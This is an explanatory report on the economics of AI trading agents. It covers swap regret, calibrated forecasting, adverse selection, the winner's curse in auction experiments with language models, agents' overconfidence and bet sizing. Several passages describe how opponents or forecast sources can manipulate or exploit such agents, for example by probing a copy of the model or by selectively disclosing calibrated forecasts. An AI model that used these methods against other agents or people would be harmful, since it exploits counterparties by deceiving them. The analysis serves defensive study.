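The opponent would like to play Bottom while the agent plays Right, but it cannot get this outcome by committing to a strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the agent's best response is Middle, and the opponent loses $2 a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, at best it breaks even on average when the agent plays Right. Its Stackelberg value is therefore $0.

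Suppose the agent always plays the action that would have earned the most so far, and the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Left would have earned | Middle would have earned | Right would have earned | Agent plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $50 | −$500 | $0 | Left |
| 550 | $0 | −$450 | $0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −$450 | $0 | $0 | (end) |

The opponent earns nothing for 550 rounds and then $2 a round for the last 450, a total of $900. The agent ends with $0. No single action played in every round would have earned the agent more, so its external regret is zero. But its swap regret is $450, because playing Middle would have earned it $1 in each of the 450 rounds when it played Right.

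An agent that always plays the action with the best record is naive, and in other games an opponent can also cause it high external regret. But Deng and colleagues prove that the same trick works against a broad class of algorithms that rarely play an action whose past total payoff is far below the best. This class includes exponential weights and other popular algorithms with no external regret.

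An agent with no swap regret avoids the trap, Hartline explains, because it keeps a separate record of the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new record, in which Middle soon does best. It then moves to Middle, and the opponent starts losing $2 a round. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour devised a way to build such an agent by running a copy of an ordinary learning algorithm for each action. Each copy learns which action, if any, should replace its own.

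Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent facing an agent with no swap regret can earn no more per round than its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by committing to a strategy in advance. The proof groups the rounds by the agent's action. Suppose the opponent played Top in 60% of the rounds in which the agent played Right. Because the agent has no swap regret, Right must have been a best response to that 60–40 mix. The opponent could therefore have earned the same average in those rounds by committing to the mix in advance, so that average can't exceed the Stackelberg value. The same is true of every other group, and therefore of the overall average.

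Low external regret is enough if the agent has only two actions or if one side's gain is always the other's loss. With two actions, the possible swaps are to replace the first with the second, the second with the first, or both at once. Each single swap has the same effect as playing one action throughout, and the gain from making both is the sum of their separate gains. Repeated offers of the same bet, which the agent can accept or decline, meet both conditions. Haggling over goods usually meets neither, since there are many possible offers and both sides can gain from a deal.

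Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If some sequence of payoffs gives an agent a total swap regret of R, then in some game an opponent can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the whole sequence. In the game they construct, the opponent's payoff in each round is half of what the agent would have gained from the best swap in hindsight, which adds up to R/2. The opponent's Stackelberg value is zero, because if it had to commit to a strategy and the agent responded optimally, no swap would help the agent.

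Together, the two results mean that an agent is safe from this kind of manipulation in every game of this type if and only if it has no swap regret. An agent with high swap regret will not necessarily lose money in a particular market, because the game in the proof is artificial. The opponent must also know which sequence will mislead the agent, although it could search for one by practising against a copy of the same model.

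### Agents that forecast their opponent

The agent that lost to the Top-then-Bottom trick was in effect a badly calibrated forecaster. Playing the action with the best record amounts to assuming that the opponent will play Top as often as it has so far. The agent acted as if the chance of Top were 91% (500 rounds out of 550) when it first switched to Right, and 50% by the end, but the opponent never played Top while the agent was playing Right.

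Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023) study calibrated agents in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*. In each round, the agent forecasts the opponent's strategy without seeing it and plays the best response to the forecast. The calibration requirement is fairly mild, because the average forecast only has to match the opponent's average behaviour across all the rounds in which the forecasts led to the same action.

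Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the opponent's average payoff can then exceed its Stackelberg value by at most an amount proportional to the agent's calibration error. If the agent has a fixed rule for breaking ties, the limit is the error multiplied by the opponent's number of moves, the agent's number of actions, and the opponent's highest possible payoff. For example, if the opponent has two moves and a highest payoff of $1, and the agent has three actions and an error of 0.01, the opponent can average at most 6 cents a round above its Stackelberg value.

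An agent can become calibrated against an opponent who is trying to prove its forecasts wrong, but only if the opponent can't predict its next forecast. Hu and Wu explain that an opponent who can predict it can play Bottom whenever the agent puts the chance of Top above 50%, and Top otherwise, which keeps the calibration error at 0.5 or higher. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that an agent can become calibrated over time against any opponent by picking its forecasts partly at random, so that the opponent may know the odds of each forecast but not which one will come up.

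Language models can be quite predictable, as GPT-OSS-120B was in Andrews and Sarkar's tests. An opponent with a copy of such an agent, including its instructions and its record of the game, could often predict its next forecast and make it wrong.

### Limits of the guarantee

The agent's forecasts must be about the opponent's moves, and a good record at forecasting elections or share prices is little evidence that it can predict what a particular seller will do next. None of these works shows that any language model meets the conditions. The theorems require small errors against every possible sequence of moves, and a test can cover only some of them. The theorems also assume that each round's payoffs depend only on that round's moves, which is untrue if the agent can run out of money.

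The guarantee limits the opponent's gain, but it can leave the agent with very little. Suppose a laptop cost the seller $200 and the agent would pay at most $350. A seller that commits to charging $349 takes $149 of the $150 the two sides could share. A calibrated agent predicts the price correctly and pays it, because a $1 gain is better than none. Deng and colleagues note that the Stackelberg value is at least as high as the opponent's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. An agent that always responds optimally to what it expects may therefore do worse than one that can credibly refuse a bad price.

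Protection can also take a very long time to arrive. In one of Hartline's examples, with the small payoff set here at 1 cent, the agent earns 1 cent only if it plays Right when the opponent plays Up. The opponent earns $1 if it plays Up while the agent plays Left. The opponent's Stackelberg value is zero, because the agent prefers Right whenever there is any chance of Up. But if the agent keeps playing Left while the opponent plays Up half the time, the agent's regret is only half a cent a round and the opponent makes 50 cents a round. By Hartline's formula, a standard algorithm set up for payoffs of up to $1 would need more than 220,000 rounds to guarantee regret as low as half a cent a round, and few negotiations last that long.

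An agent needs a stronger condition to protect it when it knows something that the opponent doesn't, such as its own valuation of an item. Mansour and colleagues show that avoiding swap regret separately for each possible valuation is not enough. They prove that the agent is protected if it meets the stricter condition of avoiding polytope swap regret, which considers swaps between whole plans that each specify an action for every valuation. With 3 actions and 10 valuations there are 59,049 such plans, and the running time of their algorithm grows with that number. Most haggling involves several moves in sequence, and Hartline adds that such games also require more than an absence of swap regret.

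### Steering an agent with calibrated forecasts

Swap regret compares an agent only with others that see the same forecasts. If someone else supplies the forecasts, they can influence the agent by choosing how much to reveal. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, give an example with two equally common kinds of event, one that happens 30% of the time and one that happens 90% of the time. A source that can tell them apart is perfectly calibrated whether it forecasts 30% or 90% as appropriate or forecasts 60% every time.

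Suppose the source earns a commission whenever the agent buys a $1 contract at 69 cents. It can do better than with either of these options by saying 0.70 for all of the 90% events and half of the 30% events, and 0.30 for the rest. On average, 52.5 of every 75 events it puts at 0.70 happen, which is exactly 70%.

| The source says | Contracts bought per 100 events | Agent's average profit per 100 events |
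|---|---|---|
| 0.60 every time | 0 | $0 |
| 0.30 or 0.90 | 50 | $10.50 |
| 0.30 or 0.70 | 75 | $0.75 |

The third source sells 50% more contracts than the second and leaves the agent with almost no profit. All its forecasts are calibrated, and the agent has no swap regret, because declining every contract it bought would have left it 75 cents worse off. Economists call this kind of selective disclosure Bayesian persuasion.

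Feng and Tang also ask what a source would do if the agent tolerated a small calibration error. When the source's payoff depends only on the forecast and the agent's response, its best policy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and stay calibrated in between. To an observer, this looks like ordinary overconfidence. The tolerance does not always hurt the agent, and in one of their examples the agent does better than it would with a perfectly calibrated source.

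A source can do this without knowing the true probabilities in advance. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns from past data how to forecast in the source's interest. It comes close to the best result available from a given set of forecasting methods, while people who trust the forecasts have almost no swap regret. Checking the source's record would not reveal the strategy, because events it forecasts at 0.70 happen 70% of the time. The agent would need its own information to distinguish the 30% events from the 90% ones.

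## Why can a calibrated agent still lose to a better-informed one?

Someone flips a fair coin, looks at it, and offers to sell an agent a contract for 40 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. The agent gives heads a 50% probability, which is perfectly calibrated, so it expects to gain 10 cents. But the person makes this offer only after seeing tails, so the agent loses its 40 cents every time. After seeing heads, the person instead offers to buy the contract from the agent for 60 cents. The agent again expects to gain 10 cents, but it loses 40 cents because it has to pay out $1.

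This is an extreme case of adverse selection. Half of all flips land heads, as the agent says, but every flip it buys on lands tails. To keep its money, an agent has to be calibrated on the deals both sides accept, which is harder than being calibrated across all questions.

When the agent changes its prices, it also changes which deals are accepted. Suppose secondhand laptops are worth anything from $0 to $400 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to the agent. Only the owners know which laptops are good. If the agent offers $200, only owners who value their laptops at less than that accept. Those laptops are worth an average of $150 to the agent, so it loses $50 per purchase, even though the average across all the laptops is $300. If it cuts its offer to $150, the owners of the better ones drop out, the rest are worth an average of $112.50 to it, and it loses $37.50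 per purchase. At any price up to $400, the agent loses on average a quarter of what it pays. Without a way to inspect the laptops, it should offer nothing, even though each one is worth more to the agent than to its owner.

### Bet or update

One response is to treat every offer as evidence. When someone who may know more offers a bet, the agent should either take it or revise its probability until the bet no longer looks profitable. Under this "bet or update" rule, the agent doesn't have to trade at 50% with someone who has seen the coin, but if it declines, it must revise its own 50% estimate.

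Rischel (2019), in *Bets and updating*, applies this reasoning to an election. A voter gives each of two candidates a 50% chance. A stranger offers to pay $20 if the first candidate wins, in return for $10 if the second one does. The voter expects to gain $5. But the bet breaks even if the first candidate's chance is one in three, so a stranger who wants to make money presumably thinks it is lower. How much the voter should change their estimate depends on how much each of them is likely to know. An offer to bet $10,000 is stronger evidence than an offer to bet $10, because few people risk that much on a guess.

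An agent can also update too much. If it adopts the odds implied by every offer, it will be hard to beat by betting, but anyone can shift its forecast by risking a few cents. Suppose a shop's agent is deciding how many umbrellas to order, and a rival wants it to order too few. The rival offers to sell it, for 1 cent, a contract that pays 5 cents if it rains. The price suggests the seller puts the chance of rain below 20%. The agent declines the bet, lowers its forecast to 20% and cuts its order. The rival has spent nothing, and would have lost at most 4 cents if the agent had taken the bet.

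Rischel illustrates this awkward trade-off with two imagined superintelligences that can predict both the election and the voter's reactions. Omega mainly wants the voter's money, so it offers only losing bets that the voter will accept. Omicron mainly wants the voter to believe something false, so it offers only bets that the voter will refuse after updating in the wrong direction. A voter who tends to accept will mostly hear from Omega, and one who tends to update will mostly hear from Omicron. The best policy seems to be to do neither, which means declining a bet that still looks excellent. One reply to the essay points out that if the predictors are good enough, neither has any reason to approach such a voter. Real counterparties are less capable, but one that can test its offers on a copy of an agent has some of the same predictive power.

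In another reply to Rischel, the writer Gwern describes how bookmakers worry about losing to well-informed bettors but also want to learn from them. The bookmakers limit these customers to small bets and then adjust their odds in response.

### How a market maker sets its prices

A market maker constantly quotes a price at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell. It can't choose its customers, and some of them know more than it does. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that informed customers create a gap, called the spread, between the two prices, even if the market maker is indifferent to risk and makes no profit on average.

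Touzo, Marsili and Zagier (2020), in *Information thermodynamics of financial markets*, work with a simple version of the model. An asset is worth either $1 or nothing. Informed traders know which, and buy or sell accordingly. The others trade for reasons of their own and are equally likely to buy or sell. If the two values are equally likely and 20 of every 100 traders are informed, the market maker can expect these orders:

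| | If the asset is worth $1 | If the asset is worth $0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 informed traders | 20 buy | 20 sell |
| 80 other traders | 40 buy, 40 sell | 40 buy, 40 sell |
| Total | 60 buy, 40 sell | 40 buy, 60 sell |

Sixty of every 100 buy orders arrive when the asset is worth $1, so the market maker should charge 60 cents. Only 40 of every 100 sell orders arrive when it is worth $1, so the market maker should pay 40 cents. It thinks the asset is worth 50 cents on average, but it never trades at that price. It gains an average of 10 cents from each of the 80 uninformed traders and loses 40 cents to each of the 20 informed ones, so it breaks even, with $8 gained and $8 lost.

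More generally, if a fraction ν of traders is informed and the two values are equally likely, the prices are

buy at (1 − ν)/2, sell at (1 + ν)/2,

so the spread equals ν. These prices are calibrated on accepted deals, since assets sold at 60 cents turn out to be worth $1 in 60% of cases.

The market maker therefore has to estimate how many of its customers are informed, as well as what the asset is worth. If it quotes 40 and 60 cents when half of the traders are informed, it gains $5 from the 50 uninformed traders and loses $20 to the 50 informed ones. An agent could be perfectly calibrated about assets and still make this mistake, particularly if informed traders seek it out because its spread is narrow.

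The market maker also learns from each trade. After selling once at 60 cents, it raises its estimate from 0.50 to 0.60 and offers the next customer a chance to sell at 50 cents or buy at 69. Touzo and colleagues show that both prices eventually converge on the true value. This form of "bet or update" costs more to abuse, because the market maker changes its mind only after someone has paid. An uninformed trader trying to push the price up loses an average of 10 cents on the first purchase and 19 cents on the second.

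*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an older account of market making, in which a market maker survives only if it earns more from customers who need to trade than it loses to better-informed customers. Widening the bid-ask spread increases those earnings and reduces those losses, but competitors limit how wide the spread can be.

In simulations described in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers tended to earn more as the market as a whole became better informed. Adverse selection cost them most when the price had drifted far from the asset's value, and a fairly small group of informed traders could then trigger a sharp reversal. The market makers that traded most aggressively built up the largest holdings during the reversal and later had to unwind them at worse prices. The simple model omits this risk because it ignores the cost of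 holding assets.

If every trader in the model were informed, the market maker would have to buy at $0 and sell at $1, and nobody could gain by trading. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a broader version of this result, known as the no-trade theorem, in 1982. If traders are rational, started with the same beliefs, and have already made every exchange that benefits both sides, new private information gives them no reason to trade, because each side takes the other's willingness to trade as a bad sign. Real people trade anyway because they need cash, want to reduce a risk, or disagree. An agent buying the laptop therefore has less reason to worry if the seller is moving abroad and can't take it than if the seller has no apparent reason to sell.

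### The winner's curse

In an auction, an agent can suffer from adverse selection even if nobody knows the item's value. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) traces the discovery of this effect to three petroleum engineers, who noticed in 1971 that oil companies were earning unexpectedly little from the drilling leases they won at auction. A lease is worth about the same to any company, but each company has its own estimate of the oil underground. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high.

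Suppose an item is worth the same unknown amount to four bidders. Each receives a signal, an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within $12 of the true value. On average, the four signals divide this $24 range into five equal gaps of $4.80, so the highest signal is $4.80 below the top of the range and $7.20 above the true value. With n bidders and signals within ε of the value, the average excess is

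ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

Each bidder's signal is right on average over all the items it sees, but too high on average over the items it wins. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, four bidders who each bid their signal will lose an average of $7.20 when they win, so they would have to bid $7.20 below their signals to break even. The winning signal is too high by an average of $4 with two bidders and $9 with seven.

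In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. The second-highest of four signals is on average $2.40 too high, so the same bidders would lose $2.40 per win. This format gives careless bidders some protection, but less as their number grows. With seven bidders, the loss is $6 per win.

### GPT-4o in the auction laboratory

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions among language models and compared the results with published experiments on people. They mainly used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Each bidder received the rules, its own signal or valuation, and an instruction to maximise expected profit. It then wrote a short plan, followed by a bid. In most of the experiments, bidders received no feedback from earlier auctions.

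One set of auctions followed the design of a 1986 experiment by the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin, in which the item had the same unknown value for every bidder. The table shows the winners' average profit and how often they made a profit.

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners who profited | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners who profited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
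| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | $1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | $0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 | 12% |

Losses in first-price auctions grew with the number of bidders, and no winner made money when there were seven. In second-price auctions, winners made a profit with four bidders but lost money with six or seven. Shah and colleagues report that people in Kagel and Levin's experiment lost about $1.68 per win with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. GPT-4o did worse in both cases, but the difference in dollars depends on the values and signals in each experiment, so the shared pattern of losses growing with more bidders is firmer evidence.

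The researchers also compared several models by their percentage deviation from a theoretical benchmark in auctions with three bidders. In the common-value auctions, the item was worth between $20 and $29, and each signal could be wrong by up to $20 in either direction. In the private-value auctions, each bidder knew exactly what the item was worth to it.

| | Common value, first-price | Common value, second-price | Private value, first-price | Private value, second-price |
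|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.6% | 18.2% | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 40.6% | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.2% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The figures for people are reconstructed from published summaries, and the private-value and common-value halves of the table use different benchmarks, so the two halves are not on the same scale. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025, bid almost perfectly when it knew what the item was worth to it, but made substantial errors when it had to consider what winning would reveal about the item's value. Being able to work out the best bid in a private-value auction is evidently not enough to avoid the winner's curse, though GPT-5-mini's common-value results come from only 30 auctions in each format.

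### What tests of newer models add

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports on common-value auctions with agents based on ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The agents lowered their bids to allow for the winner's curse, but not by enough, and they lost money when valuations were high. Feedback from earlier auctions reduced the problem. By contrast, GPT-4o's errors did not shrink when Shah and colleagues gave it feedback over 15 rounds of first-price and second-price auctions.

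How much a bidder should lower its bid also depends on how its rivals bid. The standard equilibrium strategy assumes that rivals follow it too. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* finds that this strategy may not be the best response to language models that bid aggressively.

Other recent experiments leave out the unknown common value that causes the winner's curse. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models in second-price auctions with private values, where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever the others do. On average, all four models bid too little, whereas people usually bid too much. Underbidding makes an agent miss some good purchases but never makes it overpay.

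Switching to an "ascending clock" auction largely fixed the problem. In this format, the price rises in small steps, and the agent only has to decide at each step whether to stay in. With values of up to $49, GPT-4o's average underbid fell from $3.30 to $0.50, and that of Gemma 3 27B, a downloadable Google model, fell from $5.30 to $0.30. The agents couldn't see when their rivals dropped out, so the improvement came from the simpler choice rather than extra information. Setting out the possible payoffs also roughly halved the errors. Zhu and colleagues report that more capable models already bid close to their true values and had little to gain.

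Telling the models to think about their opponents' beliefs generally made them play worse. This makes sense in a private-value auction, where those beliefs don't matter. But a bidder in a common-value auction has to think about its rivals to avoid the winner's curse, so advice that helps in one kind of auction may hurt in the other.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests models released in 2026 as sellers. An agent competed with three rule-based merchants to supply 24 customers over about 79 rounds, choosing a product and a price for each customer without knowing the customer's preferences. The rules barred bids below cost, so no sale could lose money, but the agent could still win a sale at too low a price. An easy win suggested that it could have charged more.

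Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% of the sales and Claude Opus 4.6 won 67.8%, but Opus made more money because it earned over $2.20 per sale, compared with Gemini's $1.83. The best agent captured less than a third of the profit available to a merchant with perfect hindsight. More reasoning helped a great deal overall, with GPT-5.4 earning $266 with none and $1,936 at a high setting. It won more sales, but it also increased the amount agents lost by charging too little. These losses combine the effects of poor information about customers and weak pricing, so we can infer little about calibration from them.

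Markets made up entirely of language models may work badly too. In Struski, Swistak and colleagues' *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices. Prices approached the equilibrium more slowly than in experiments with people, or never reached it, so the agents captured less of the possible gains from trade.

### How a seller can exploit or protect such bidders

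When a bidder overpays, the seller collects the money. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the "wallet game", which the economist Paul Klemperer introduced in 1998. Alice and Bob each have a wallet containing between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only how much is in their own. An auctioneer takes both wallets and sells them together in a second-price auction.

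Alice has $30. She expects Bob to have $50, so she values the two wallets at $80 and bids that. If Bob reasons the same way, Alice wins only when he has less than $30, or $15 on average. When she wins, she pays Bob's bid, which averages $65, for wallets worth an average of $45, so she loses $20 on average. Her estimate of $50 was right for Bob's wallet in general but much too high for the cases she wins.

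If both players took this into account, each would bid twice the amount in their own wallet. Alice would bid $60 and never lose money by winning, because she would outbid Bob only if his wallet held less than hers. Across all possible wallets, the auctioneer earns an average of about $67 from such players and about $83 from players who bid as Alice did. The auctioneer doesn't need to know what is in either wallet to earn the extra $17 or so.

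Naive players can bid too little as well as too much. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses a version of the game that Avery and Kagel tested on people in 1997, in which each signal lies between 1 and 4 and the prize is worth the sum of the two. A naive bidder with a signal of 1 bids 3.5, above the equilibrium bid of 2, but one with a signal of 4 bids 6.5, below the equilibrium bid of 8. Telling an agent to bid less would therefore correct some of its bids and make others worse. Chen and colleagues note that people's bids in this game resembled the naive strategy much more than the equilibrium.

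Economists call these bidders "cursed". In Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's 2005 model, a cursed bidder predicts its rivals' bids correctly but underestimates how much those bids depend on what the rivals know. A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. Alice has χ = 1 and expects the wallets to be worth $80 if she wins. With χ = 0 she would expect $45, and with χ = 0.5 she would expect $62.50, halfway between. A seller who could estimate χ from an agent's past bids could predict how much it will overpay. The GPT-4o results suggest that a seller could also exploit the mistake without estimating χ, by inviting more bidders.

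Some sellers have reasons to protect their customers. Bidders who lose money may stay away from later auctions, and a phone company that overpays for radio frequencies may go bankrupt and leave the public without service. Chen and colleagues therefore design auctions in which even a cursed bidder never pays more than the item is worth. The seller can compensate bidders who overestimate the value, but the paper shows that this would sometimes cost far more than the items are worth.

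The alternative is to cancel the sale whenever the winner has overestimated the value. In the wallet game, a fully cursed winner always assumes that the other wallet holds $50, so the auctioneer should sell only if the loser's wallet holds at least $50, which happens in a quarter of cases. With many bidders and an item whose value is the sum of their signals, Chen and colleagues prove that this method preserves at least half of the total value that a perfect auction would create. But if the item is worth as much as the highest signal, the method preserves nothing. The winner has the highest signal but always allows for the chance that someone else's is higher, so the winner overestimates every item and the seller can never sell.

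## How overconfident are AI agents, and what does it cost them in trading?

AI agents tend to overestimate their chances of success. This hurts them in trading because they take bets they should decline and stake too much on good ones. Newer models are better calibrated on average, but some are still badly wrong when they disagree strongly with the market, which is when they have the most reason to bet.

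### Do agents know when they will succeed?

Software tasks are good for measuring overconfidence because tests show whether an agent's code works. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models the same 100 tasks, each requiring substantial changes to an existing program. A second agent, built on the same model, read the code and estimated the chance that it was correct. The estimates averaged 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but only 35% of its solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

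Claude's estimates also barely distinguished working solutions from failed ones. Given one of each, Claude rated the working one higher about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Estimates made before the work began were slightly better, perhaps because plausible-looking code is reassuring, but the difference could be due to chance.

Telling the second agent to look for bugs lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, a standard statistical correction of the original estimates cut the error to 0.01. But no such correction can show which solutions will fail, and GPT's corrected estimates are roughly the same for every solution.

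*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers more and newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its 15 models worked on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, then rated their own confidence. Recent models, especially Claude models, are noticeably better calibrated. They are also better at telling their successes from their failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest models are worse at this than older ones.

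The same study found that faulty test tasks can make agents look overconfident. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original customer-service test, 24 contained errors. An agent that solves such a task and says so gets marked as confidently wrong. Measured calibration improved when the researchers removed these tasks.

All these measurements rely on asking agents to state their confidence as a percentage. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) explains that most commercial models don't expose their internal probabilities, and that sampling many answers at each step is usually too slow and expensive.

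### How good are their forecasts?

Models from late 2025 were overconfident about world events too. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Expert human forecasters do better on similar questions, typically scoring 0.15 to 0.20, with a calibration error of 0.03 to 0.05. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the frontier models in this test were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than they would have by always forecasting the base rate.

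Later figures look much better. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) measured calibration errors of 0.011 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.013 for GPT-5.2 and 0.017 for Gemini 3, each over thousands of markets. But the models saw current market data when making these forecasts, and Gemini 3 stayed within 5 percentage points of the price 81% of the time. A forecaster that always repeated the price would be as well calibrated as the market and would have no reason to trade.

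Forecasts from more recent models do contain some information that the market price doesn't. In a further set of 94,453 forecasts, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 all had slightly better Brier scores than the market.

An agent with a low average calibration error can also be badly overconfident when it disagrees strongly with the market. GPT-5.2 and five other models that Gu and colleagues group with it had an average error of only 0.024. But when their forecasts differed from the price by 50 to 70 percentage points, they won 16% of their bets, even though an agent that disagrees by that much must give its own side at least a 50% chance. These forecasts made up only 3% of the total, so they barely affected the average, but a trader who bets more when the gap between forecast and price is larger would have staked the most on them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini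 3 rarely disagreed so strongly with the market, and their win rate stayed roughly flat as disagreements grew to 50 points.

Small, older models can be overconfident nearly all the time. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, bet against one another on the answers to factual questions. The agents stated confidence between 90% and 100%, but a single copy chose the right answer only 70% of the time. Each agent staked a share of its wealth equal to its confidence minus the price. At a price of 80 cents, an agent that was 95% sure would stake 15% of its wealth, which is a bad bet if it is right only 70% of the time.

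The other agents did little to correct these mistakes because they tended to make the same ones. Begin and colleagues estimate that the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 68% of the time. The questions are built around common misconceptions, which may exaggerate how often the copies err together, and the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

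### From overconfidence to oversized bets

An agent that has found a good bet must still decide how much to stake. The usual starting point is the Kelly criterion, published in 1956, which maximises the long-run growth rate of a bettor's wealth. If a $1 contract costs q and the agent puts the chance of a payout at p, it should stake this fraction of its wealth:

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

Suppose the price is 0.50 and the true chance is 0.60. The agent would maximize its expected log growth by staking 20% of its wealth. If it estimates the chance at 0.70, it stakes 40% instead. At this price, a win earns the agent as much as it staked, so if it stakes a fraction f of its wealth, its expected log growth per bet is 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

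| | Estimate of 0.60 | Estimate of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth staked | 20% | 40% |
| Effect of a win on wealth | × 1.2 | × 1.4 |
| Effect of a loss on wealth | × 0.8 | × 0.6 |
| Expected log growth per bet | +0.020 | −0.002 |
| $100 after 60 wins and 40 losses | $749 | $78 |

The overconfident agent has a real advantage but still ends up poorer in a typical run. One win and one loss leave it with 84% of its wealth (1.4 × 0.6), compared with 96% for the other agent. It earns more on average, 8% of its wealth per bet instead of 4%, but that average comes from a few very lucky runs.

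The counterparty loses an average of 10 cents on each contract, however many the agent buys, because it sells them for 50 cents when they are worth 60. The agent's wealth still shrinks because its bets are too large, even if nobody is exploiting it.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give a more general formula. If the true probabilities are p*, an agent that follows the Kelly criterion has an expected log growth of

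D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a set of probabilities is from the true one. In the example, the price and the agent's estimate are both 10 percentage points off. But D is 0.02014 for the price and 0.02258 for the estimate, so the agent is slightly further from the truth by this measure and its wealth shrinks by about 0.0024 per bet.

Many bettors stake only a fraction of what the Kelly formula recommends, because their estimates may be wrong. If the overconfident agent staked a quarter of the recommended amount, it would bet 10% of its wealth. Its wealth would then grow at a rate of 0.015 per bet, about three-quarters of the best possible rate.

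### Why an accurate forecaster can lose

Gu and colleagues look for a way of betting that is sure to make money on average whenever the agent's forecasts are more accurate than the market's prices. They call their answer proper betting, and each proper scoring rule has its own version. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no contract, the agent should hold a number of contracts proportional to p − q, selling if the number is negative. If it buys 2(p − q) contracts, its expected profit is

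(market's Brier score − agent's Brier score) + (p − q)² − liquidity loss.

The score gap is the difference between the market's and the agent's Brier scores, and it is positive if the agent is more accurate. The squared disagreement (p − q)² is the Bregman divergence for the Brier score. The liquidity loss is the extra amount the agent pays because its own order moves the price.

With the numbers from the Kelly example, the agent buys 0.4 contracts, each worth 10 cents more than it costs, and makes 4 cents on average. It is as accurate as the market, so the score gap is zero and all 4 cents come from the divergence, 0.20². An agent that is less accurate than the market can also profit if it is right that the contract is underpriced. If the agent puts the chance at 0.90, which is far too high, it buys 0.8 contracts and makes 8 cents on average, because the score gap is −8 cents and the divergence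 is 16 cents.

The Kelly criterion gives no such guarantee. Gu and colleagues describe an event with three possible outcomes:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agent's estimate | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| True chance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Contracts under Kelly, per $1 of wealth | 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.40 |
| Contracts under proper betting | −0.32 | +0.44 | −0.12 |

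Both the agent and the market are far from the truth, but the agent is slightly closer by the Brier score. Under Kelly, it divides its dollar in proportion to its estimates and loses 28 cents on average. With proper betting, its expected profit is 14 cents. Kelly bets depend on the ratio of estimate to price. The agent's estimate for C is 40% of the price, so it buys very little of C, the outcome that usually happens. Proper bets depend on the difference between estimate and price, which is only 6 percentage points for C, so the agent mostly sells the overpriced A.

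Whether an agent is more accurate than the market therefore depends on the scoring rule. This agent is less accurate on the logarithmic score, which determines growth under Kelly betting. Gu and colleagues prove that, if liquidity losses are small, proper betting is essentially the only strategy that always turns an advantage on a given scoring rule into an average profit.

They tested this on 18 combinations of model and prompt, using past Kalshi and Polymarket prices. The table gives results for the Brier version as percentages of the money staked. Rounding affects some totals.

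| | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | +45.6 | −6.8 |

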